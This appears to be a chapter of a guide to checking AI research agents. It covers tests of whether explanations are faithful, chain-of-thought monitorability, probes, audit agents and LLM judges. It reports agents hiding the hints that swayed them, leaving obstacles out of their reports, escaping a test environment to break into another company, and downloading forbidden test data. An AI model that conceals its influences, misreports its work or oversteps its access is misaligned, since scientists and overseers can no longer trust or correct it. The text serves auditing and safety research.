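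A laboratory can measure how often its agent's conclusions follow the user's expectations by giving it the same data and question in three versions. In one, the scientist says she expects a benefit, in another she says she expects harm, and in the third she gives no opinion. If the conclusion changes with her expectation on 10 of 50 questions, the estimated rate is 20%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 34%. The laboratory should also repeat the neutral version to see how often the conclusion changes by chance.

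Hiding the hypothesis from the agent is a more direct safeguard. A colleague can label the two sets of results A and B, and reveal which is which only after the agent has finished its statistical analysis. The agent may still guess from file names or dataset sizes, so someone has to remove those clues first.

### Bias inherited from data

An unbiased search can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the available studies are biased. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated a large set of psychology studies. Vaccaro reports that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and that the effects in the replications were about half as large. An agent that faithfully summarized every original paper would have been far too confident in their findings.

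These figures are more than a decade old and cover one field, so they aren't an error rate for science in general. A replication can also fail because it is too small or differs from the original study. Still, the figures show why an average over all available papers, like the one used as the reference in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, may be far from the truth.

Inflated effects also lead to later experiments that are too small. Suppose an agent uses a published effect to plan a study with an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the true effect is half as large, the chance falls to about 29%, and the study would need four times as many participants to get back to 80%. The agent should plan for a smaller effect than the published one, and search trial registries and preregistered studies for results that never reached a journal.

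Datasets can have similar gaps, as A-Lab's database did with disordered crystals. In the photograph project, the wrong labels may be concentrated among a few rare cell types. If the agent removes every suspicious photograph, it could discard most of the photographs of those cells while raising overall accuracy. Before approving the cleaned dataset, a biologist should compare the number of photographs of each cell type before and after cleaning, and the paper should report accuracy separately for each type.

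## Testing the agent's explanations

A scientist who suspects that an agent picked a dataset for convenience can ask it why, but the reason it gives may have played no part in the choice. How to test the answer depends on what kind of explanation it is.

### Four kinds of explanation

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Models trained to produce long chains of thought are called *reasoning models*. An agent may also write a rationale after making a choice. Neither text necessarily reveals what influenced the choice, and neither is a theory of why a finding is true.

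| Explanation | Question it answers | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | What did the model write on the way to its choice? | A developer or auditor looking for clues |
| Rationale written afterward | How does the agent justify the choice? | The scientist who has to approve it |
| Account of influences | Which inputs would have changed the choice if they had been different? | Anyone checking for bias or hidden shortcuts |
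| Scientific explanation | Why does the finding hold, and where should it stop holding? | Other scientists who want to build on it |

In the photograph project, the agent might give a rationale for its choice of method, such as that the method finds mislabeled photographs accurately. It might also give a scientific explanation, such as that cleaning the labels helps because the classifier no longer memorizes mistakes. The explanation could be correct even if the rationale is not.

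In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between interpretability and explainability. *Interpretability* is how well a person can understand a model's internal workings, which matters mainly to developers, researchers and auditors. *Explainability* is the ability to justify an output in terms that make sense to its users. They point out that most methods for either were built to explain a single output, whereas an agent's result depends on a long series of steps.

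### Planting a cue

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the agent's decision. Nobody can tell this from the text alone, so testers usually add a cue to the prompt, or remove one, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

Suppose the agent has to choose between methods A and B, and its instructions happen to include the sentence "Our group developed method B." The agent chooses B and writes that B had the higher validation accuracy. This claim is true and would pass a check against the result file, which gives 72.4% for B and 72.1% for A.

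A colleague then repeats the decision 20 times with the hint and 20 times with a neutral sentence in its place. The agent chooses B in 17 runs with the hint and six without it. If the hint had no effect, a gap this large would appear only about once in 1,000 such tests.

The agent would probably have chosen B in about six of the 17 cases without the hint, so the hint changed about 11 choices. All 17 explanations cite accuracy, and three mention the hint. Even if those three are all among the 11, only about 27% of the explanations that should have mentioned the hint did so.

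The colleague can also test the stated reason by swapping the two accuracies in the copy of the results that the agent sees. If accuracy decided the choice, the agent should now usually choose A. If it still chooses B in 16 of 20 runs, accuracy mattered much less than the agent claimed. These runs need a label in the log so that nobody mistakes the swapped numbers for real results.

The main weakness of this test is that it covers only the cues somebody thought to vary. An explanation that mentions the hint may still omit other cues that influenced the answer, such as the order of the options or a remark in an earlier message.

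### What researchers have measured

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite corrupted reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

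Reasoning models still often fail to mention hints that change their answers. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of such hints and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely had any effect.

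| What the hint told the model | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least often are the ones a research agent is most likely to encounter, since scientists often mention their opinions and agents often see their own earlier choices. Models acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time overall, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably more faithful.

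These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's second method accepted any matching keyword and sent the remaining cases to three other models. It gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as its own conclusion, which would pass a keyword search but not a stricter test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that any of these percentages apply to its own agent, especially as answering a multiple-choice question is very different from planning an experiment.

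The difference between the reasoning and the final answer is more consistent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, keywords for the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. A short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the evidence doesn't establish Young's interpretation of a similar gap as systematic suppression. A scientist who reads only the answer still misses the influence. If the model exposes its reasoning, the laboratory should save that reasoning with the rationale.

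Final reports can omit other inconvenient facts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

### How far to rely on visible reasoning

A model's reasoning can be useful to an auditor without being completely faithful. *Monitorability* is the degree to which someone can identify particular aspects of a model's behavior, such as whether it is about to cause harm. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehavior is imperfect but promising, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that the way developers build and train future models could remove this opportunity.

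The opposing view is that visible reasoning invites misplaced confidence. A reader who sees pages of careful argument may assume that nothing else influenced the result. Young warns that monitoring gives a false sense of security if models' reasoning omits what influences them. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, although Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across the 12 models.

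A calculation shows how much both views depend on the acknowledgment rate. Suppose a hint sways 30 of 100 decisions, and the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If it acknowledges 70% of the influential hints, or 21 of the 30, its reasoning doesn't mention the hint in the other 79 decisions. The hint still swayed nine of those (11%). At an acknowledgment rate of 25%, that share rises to about 24%, only slightly below the 30% an auditor would assume without reading the reasoning.

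An auditor should therefore investigate any admission in the agent's reasoning, such as a statement that it will drop a run because the score is low. But the absence of an admission is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and a laboratory usually doesn't know how often its agent admits such things.

Visible reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, although most of the evidence came from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined two abilities that could make reasoning less revealing. Models got better at solving problems without writing out any steps with better pretraining and some changes in model design.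 Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can increase their ability to control what the chain of thought contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, so they don't depend on what the model writes about itself. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognize a pattern in the activations. *Circuit analysis* tries to trace which parts of the model carry out a particular computation. Young cites research that used probes to find information about an answer's correctness that was missing from the written reasoning.

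Developers already use probes for monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses them as the first of several layers. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript. OpenAI replayed an earlier incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay tested all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

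A laboratory generally can't see the activations of a hosted model. If it runs a model on its own computers, it could train a probe on decisions from the planted-cue test and use it to flag later decisions that a similar cue might have influenced. The laboratory would still need to check the flagged decisions, because a probe can show that the model represented the cue without showing that the cue affected the choice. For now, probes can help decide which decisions to examine, but they can't reliably explain why an agent chose one experiment over another.

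### Explanations that contradict the agent's own data

Even a faithful explanation can be scientifically unsound. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) tested whether agents could find a sound way to distinguish muons from electrons in a simulated detector buried in ice. Both particles produce flashes of light when they travel through ice faster than light does. The agents had to tell them apart using the arrival times of the light particles, or photons, at one detector.

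The share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first one can distinguish muons from electrons. At a distance of 10 meters, it was about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The standard deviation of the arrival times is almost the same for both particles at 10 meters and separates them only farther away.

Eulig ran 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models, using four sets of instructions. He counted the cases in which an agent's method worked on the data it presented, but the agent's explanation contradicted its own data or was more general than the data supported.

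| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Open question with five required steps, including self-criticism | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The working measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background containing a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

In the Claude case with the false background, the instructions included the claim that electrons should have the larger share of early photons. The agent checked its data and rightly rejected the claim. It then chose the spread of arrival times as its main measure, explaining that the geometry of a muon's path spreads those times by 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its table, the spread at 10 meters was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely above the 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early-photon measure on the grounds that the direction of the difference varied, although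 muons had the higher value at all three distances in the table.

The three agents with the open question made a subtler mistake. They measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's total duration, which was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons at 10 meters. They concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones usually lengthened the duration so much that most of the others fell in its first quarter. When the burst was measured over a fixed nanosecond, it was sharper for muons.

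Eulig recommends a check for explanations that claim to hold generally. The check is to use the explanation to predict which group should score higher under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then compare the prediction with data from those conditions. This flagged four of the seven cases. The three agents that gave the sharper-burst explanation had limited their claims to certain distances, so exposing their mistake required a second check, which recalculated the result with a measure already known to work. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new cases.

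A failed prediction can also be due to chance. One Gemini agent argued that muons have the wider spread, and Eulig's check flagged the claim because muons had the narrower spread in the agent's run at 25 meters. Each event produced only about four photons at that distance, and when Eulig combined many runs, muons had the wider spread again. The laboratory should therefore collect enough data for a fair test before rejecting an explanation.

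The study shows that agents can defend a useful result with a false explanation, but not how often they do. It covers one simulated detector and fairly old models, and Eulig classified every case alone. He judged only the final reports, so nobody knows whether the agents made their choices for the reasons they gave, though the explanation another physicist reads would be wrong either way.

A version of the check would work in the photograph project. If cleaning helps because the classifier stops memorizing wrong labels, it should help more when the training set contains more wrong labels. A colleague could deliberately mislabel another 10% of the training photographs and repeat the comparison. A larger benefit would be consistent with the explanation but wouldn't prove it. A clearly smaller benefit would count against the explanation.

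### Asking for reasons that someone can test

The rationale "Method B performed better" gives a colleague almost nothing to check. A better one would be "I chose B over A because its mean validation accuracy was 72.4% over five runs, compared with 72.1% (results.csv, rows 11–20). I would have chosen A if its mean had been higher." The colleague can open those rows and may find that each method's scores vary by a full point between runs, so a 0.3-point difference is no reason to prefer either. She should also confirm that the rows describe the right runs, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a number can appear in an agent's files without supporting the stated reason.

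The last sentence of that rationale is also a prediction about the agent's behavior, which the colleague can test by swapping the accuracies. The agent can make the decision again from a saved state, so she doesn't need to repeat the training. Forty repetitions would still be excessive for a minor decision such as the color of a plot, so the laboratory should reserve this test for decisions that could change the conclusion, such as the choice of method, dataset or exclusions.

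To repeat a decision fairly, the colleague also needs the rejected alternatives from the decision log, with the evidence available for each at the time. If the agent lists the alternatives afterward, it may include only those that make its choice look good.

A program can make some decisions. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code and the code produces the answer, so the stated steps are the ones that determined the answer. The agent in the photograph project could write a rule that selects the method with the highest mean accuracy over five runs, and ordinary software could apply it. The hint about method B could then affect the choice only through the rule or the experiments behind the scores, and a person can inspect both. This won't work for decisions that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether a surprising result deserves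 another month of work.

A rationale should never be the only support for a claim. If the agent excludes 50 photographs because they looked "unreliable" and can't give a more specific reason, a biologist should examine them without knowing how they affect the accuracy. Until then, the paper should report the result both with and without those photographs.

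## Auditing a finished project

While a project is running, a colleague who doubts one of the agent's choices can have the experiment redone. An auditor usually arrives after the paper is finished, when a journal, a funder or another laboratory wants to know whether to rely on it. The auditor may be a person or an *audit agent*, an AI agent that inspects the trace of another agent's project to check its claims. A long project can leave millions of words of logs, so even an audit agent needs to know where to look first.

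### Seven steps

Suppose the final report of the photograph project contains 212 claims. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the scope. The auditor records the hashes of the report and the stored files, so that nobody can quietly correct them during the audit. She also writes down what will count as an error. A difference in rounding might not, but a number from the wrong run would.
2. List the claims. She divides the report into single statements herself instead of asking the agent to do it. The list includes statements without numbers, such as "both classifiers had the same training schedule".
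3. Rank them by consequence. For each claim, she asks whether the conclusion would survive if the claim were false. Suppose 12 claims are critical in this sense, including the two-point gain in accuracy and the statement that the test photographs played no part in training.
4. Trace a sample. She follows all 12 critical claims, and a random sample of the other 200, back to the result files, code or published sources. For each one, she decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
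5. Rerun the critical ones. She restores the stored code and data on a clean computer and repeats the analyses behind the 12 claims. For the main result, a colleague also writes a new loading script, since the agent's own script would reproduce any leak.
6. Look for missing runs. She compares the report with the job scheduler's list and the bill for computing time. Forty runs of 20 minutes each should take about 13 hours. If the bill is for 22 hours, she asks what the agent did in the other nine.
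7. Report what was not checked. She lists the claims she didn't trace and the analyses she couldn't rerun, with the reasons. She also records how long each claim took, which gives the laboratory a measured figure for audit effort.

In the second step, it is easy to overlook descriptions of the method, because numbers look more checkable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke down the judge's integrity verdicts in *Into the Unknown* by type of criterion, and found that descriptions of the work failed more often than anything else:

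| What the criterion tested | Share of verdicts that were failures |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had stated beforehand | 27% |
| The agent ran what the paper says it ran | 26% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
| The code contains no typed-in results | 1% |

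In one typical failure, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs recorded 320. In another, a paper claimed ten random seeds, but the agent had used nine. An auditor who checked only the results tables could miss both. The low figure for selective reporting may be too low, because a model can easily miss results that an agent left out, as Luo and colleagues' experiment showed.

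### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor traces 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If 5% of the claims in a very long report were wrong, each draw would have a 95% chance of picking a correct one, and all 60 would be correct only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For a sample of n claims without an error, the exact limit r comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05:

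r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 60, this gives 4.9%. The limit rises quickly if she does find errors:

| Errors found in 60 claims | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% |

She should also find the cause of each error. If a number is wrong because a script read the wrong column, she needs to check every other claim that depends on that script, including claims outside the sample.

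The photograph project has only 200 claims outside the critical group, so a sample of 60 covers 30% of them and the limit is slightly lower. If she finds no errors, at most eight of the 200 are likely to be wrong. But a random sample of 60 has a 70% chance of missing any particular claim, and one wrong claim can overturn a paper, so she checks the critical claims in full.

The calculation requires her to pick individual claims at random after the report is final. If she picks three large tables instead, she may get 60 claims that all come from one sound script. The result also applies only to this report, not to the agent's next one.

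The most doubtful assumption is that she recognizes every error in the sample. If she catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 4.9% to about 6.1% (4.9 ÷ 0.8), and she needs 74 clean claims instead of 60 to bring it back below 5%. A laboratory can estimate her detection rate by planting errors in a copy of the report and counting how many she finds.

### Planted errors in DiscoveryAgent's records

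*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to test both audit agents and people. Its research agent, also called DiscoveryAgent, carries out computational projects in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis that a scientist can choose or rewrite beforehand. After every step, the system saves the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the report so far. It also stores the code, data and figures in Git, a version-control program, and labels each version with its round and step. An auditor can therefore see what information and files the agents had at any point.

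The audit agents come in two forms. One can read and search the records but has no tools for changing files. The other can also run code, but it writes its output to a separate folder so that nobody confuses the auditor's analysis with the original. A laboratory building its own audit agent should copy this separation.

The first experiment used final reports from three systems that had each built a classifier for stars that vary in brightness: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent that kept working through repeated prompts. The researchers took 50 claims from each report and made five versions of each list, falsifying 25 claims in every version. Some falsified claims had an inflated number, some left out a caveat, and others described a validation that never took place. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

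The score in this experiment, *F1*, combines *precision*, the share of flagged claims that are false, with *recall*, the share of false claims that the auditor flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a project contains 25 false claims and an auditor flags 20 claims, 15 of which are false, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. F1 is 1 only if the auditor flags every false claim and no true ones. How good a given F1 is depends on how common false claims are. If 25 of 50 claims are false, an auditor that flags every claim also gets an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

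GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 0.965 at detecting false claims when it had DiscoveryAgent's full records. With only the report, it reached 0.268, so it must have missed most of the false claims. The low score may partly reflect justified caution, because "uncertain" didn't count as a detection and a report alone often doesn't contain enough evidence for a firmer answer. The model also scored lower with the records of the other two systems than with DiscoveryAgent's.

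The errors it missed show that records are hard to audit when the evidence is indirect or scattered. In Kosmos's report, the researchers had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the same validation data had been used both to select the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. A missing caveat leaves nothing in the report to check, so an auditor should also search the trace for warnings and see whether the report still contains them.

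When errors are rare, many of an audit agent's flags will be false alarms, as with citation checkers. Suppose the auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. These rates would produce about that score if half the claims were false. If only 5% are false, as might happen in a careful project, about 37% of its flags will be wrong.

The comparison between systems also rests on one task, and DiscoveryAgent's developers designed the test. The falsified claims may have been easier to detect in some reports than in others. Queen and colleagues had language models rate each claim's difficulty without telling them which system it came from. Among claims of similar difficulty, recall was still highest with DiscoveryAgent's records.

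### Human reviewers with an audit agent

In the second experiment, eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review a research paper generated from an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on protein mutations. The team had inserted 36 errors that contradicted the code or logs, after discarding any that were obvious or that nobody could reasonably find in the time available. Four reviewers, chosen at random, received the paper and code. The other four also received the saved records and an audit agent that could answer questions about them.

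| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four reviewers without the audit agent found one planted error between them. The difference between the groups is large, but four people per group is a very small sample, and those reviewers were not allowed to use any AI tools. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of this audit agent from the benefit of the saved records or of an ordinary coding assistant.

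Even the better-equipped reviewers found only about a tenth of the 36 errors. If an auditor tracing claims one by one had the same detection rate, finding no errors in a sample of 60 claims would be consistent with half the report's claims being wrong. Tracing individual claims should work much better than a one-hour review of a whole paper, but these figures are a good reason to measure the detection rate instead of assuming it is high.

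The reviewers also had to check the audit agent. In one session, it reported a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then recognized that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its objection. Of the 33 problems this group reported, 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be real faults in the original work or false alarms, and the matching doesn't distinguish between them.

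### A real leak, and errors of science

The audit agent also found a fault that nobody had planted. During the protein project, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data from ProteinGym, a public collection of mutation experiments, against its instructions. The audit agent traced some stored predictions to this download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the project to its state at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the agent's files more strictly, and reran the research from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

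The team had saved the state of each round, so it could keep five rounds of work instead of starting again. Such leaks may be common when agents have internet access. Kosmos had also retrieved answers and scores for the same task, so the researchers excluded it from that comparison.

All the planted errors were mismatches between the paper and the records. The same audit can miss a badly designed analysis if the agent reports it accurately. In a project on immune cells, for example, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify *paralogs*, genes that arose when an older gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. The records described this procedure correctly, but the grouping was biologically wrong and undermined that round's conclusion.

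A later audit exposed the mistake. In the same project, the researchers used audit agents to repeat an analysis of which genes might be good drug targets, this time accounting for how much each gene had been studied. Only one of the reported associations, with small-molecule drugs, remained. An audit can therefore find scientific errors when someone with the right knowledge asks the right question, but the two experiments don't measure how often that happens.

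### When a second judge disagrees

Many evaluations leave the final verdict to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades work against written criteria. A judge's verdicts can be very consistent and still depend on choices that another judge would make differently. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times. All four gradings agreed on 90% of the individual items, and the overall integrity verdict varied for only 11 of the 135 submissions.

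Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of those submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions, rubric and scoring code. The official judge had passed six of the 30 on integrity. The second judge passed 12, including five of those six. The two judges agreed on 81% of individual integrity items, but most items pass under either judge, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38.

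Both judges nevertheless put the three groups of agents in the same order:

| Agents' models | Submissions | Integrity items failed, official judge | Integrity items failed, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight (models anyone can download) | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

A second judge, a model from Anthropic, also rated OpenAI's agents best, so favoritism is less likely to fully explain the high marks they got from OpenAI's own model. The second judge was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but the differences in leniency between groups were small enough to be due to chance. A sample of 30 is too small to settle the question, especially as the second judge graded most submissions only once.

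The two judges also ran in different software and had different access to files, so the change of model may not fully explain the extra passes. Human reviewers did not decide which judge was right on the 438 items where they disagreed, so the higher pass rate could mean that the second judge missed faults or that the first was too strict.

A statement such as "40% of our agent's papers pass an integrity audit" therefore means little unless it specifies the judge, its version and its instructions. A laboratory comparing two agents should use the same judge for both and expect the ranking to be more stable than the pass rates. For a decision about a single paper, a second judge helps mainly by showing which verdicts a person should review. In this experiment, that would have been eight of the 30. Since a model's opinion is among the weakest verifiers, the laboratory should first use programs,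 such as the automatic number checker from the same study, to settle whatever they can.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A paper may pass all of these checks and still overstate what its experiments contributed. Suppose the agent in the photograph project reaches 72% accuracy after forty runs. If another agent could reach 72% from the same background reading without running any experiments, the score is real but the forty runs weren't needed to get it.

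Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a way to test this, called the Discovery Certification Protocol. Before the project starts, the laboratory registers the model, the starting information, the budget and the scoring rule. The result then has to pass a series of gates:

1. The first gate tests whether the result is a useful improvement. Its score on hidden data must beat a baseline by a margin set in advance.
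2. The second gate tests whether other agents can reach the same score without the research. Fresh agents with the same model and budget get the starting information and every web page the original agent saw, but not its history or any new measurements. They may use any valid method.
3. An optional third gate tests whether feedback helped. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point, one with truthful results from its experiments and the other with neutral messages that contain no measurements.

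At the second gate, a single success refutes the claim, because it shows that another route was already available. If every attempt fails, the protocol calculates an upper limit on the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed. It uses the same formula as for a clean sample of claims, but with a stricter confidence level of 99%. For 96 failed attempts, the limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.7%.

Repeated attempts can still miss a rare route. If fresh agents would succeed 1% of the time, 96 attempts have only about a 62% chance of including at least one success.

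In one test, the agent studied how four on-or-off choices affect a model that makes predictions from data on yacht hulls. Of the 16 possible combinations, the agent saw the results for two, measured eight and predicted the remaining six. Its completed table scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of the 96 fresh agents came within the allowed distance of that score, and the best reached 0.46. A similar test on radar data also passed the second gate.

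These passes are less impressive than they may seem, because the evaluator copied the agent's eight measurements directly into its table, while the fresh agents had to guess 14 of the 16 values. The test shows that the measurements mattered, which is unsurprising when the task is to fill in a table of measurements. It would be more informative on a problem that an agent could plausibly solve by reasoning alone.

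The protocol can also give a negative or uncertain result. In a small packing problem, a single challenger attempt produced two different valid solutions that matched the target, so the claim failed. At the third gate, nine of 30 agents with truthful yacht measurements reached the original score, and none of the 30 with neutral messages did. The protocol still returned "inconclusive" because a change to protected data had left a required check on the neutral messages incomplete, and because the measured benefit was too uncertain to meet the margin set beforehand. The original agent was also somewhat lucky, since 21 of the 30 agents that could take measurements didn't match its score.

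Ning and colleagues report that a complete audit of one database task took 504 model sessions and cost about $61. The second gate is fairly cheap even for larger projects because the fresh agents run no new experiments. The third could cost far more because each agent with truthful feedback must do real research. The researchers have so far tested the protocol only on their own small tasks, and no independent authority has issued a certificate under it.

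An auditor can use only part of the protocol on a finished project. She can give fresh agents the original starting information and see whether any of them reaches the reported score. If one does, there is another route to the result. But a newer model may have learned the published answer during training, in which case the success shows only that the result is easy to reach now. If every attempt fails, the result still doesn't qualify for a certificate, because the laboratory didn't register the test in advance. The protocol also doesn't establish who found something first, which requires a search of the literature.

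### What developers disclose

An outside auditor can follow these procedures only if the developers release the necessary records, and most don't. In the survey of 24 runnable systems by Ding and colleagues, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public seeds or traces. Only nine had any reported method for checking whether their findings were new, though this figure is less certain because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

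The survey mostly covers systems for research in computing, and only what their developers had made public, so some developers may have kept traces that an auditor could request. It also found few outside checks on the systems that work most independently. Nine systems fed their results back into the next round of work without a person involved. In seven of these, the feedback came only from mechanically rerunning the work, and in an eighth, the developers claimed validation without an external check. The ninth had external validation during its loop, but it predates language-model agents.

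Ding and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for reviewers. Each item lists a disclosure developers should make, the failure it would help expose, and the minimum acceptable evidence. The table below applies this format to the photograph project. Its entries are illustrative and based on the features the survey recorded.

| Disclosure | Failure it could expose | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
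| Code | The paper describes a different method | The exact version behind each reported result |
| Seeds and trace | Nobody can repeat the run | Seeds for all 31 finished runs, and the full log with the nine crashes |
| Rule for selecting results | The paper reports only the best attempt | A dated plan and the total number of attempts |
| Novelty check | Someone has already published the finding | The search queries, their dates and the closest earlier papers |
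| Human involvement | Nobody approved an important exclusion | Named entries in the decision log |
| Evaluation method | A lenient judge passed the work | The judge's version, instructions and individual verdicts |

If the laboratory can supply only the code, the auditor can rerun the final analysis but can't find out how many attempts came before it. Her report should then say that she couldn't search for missing runs.
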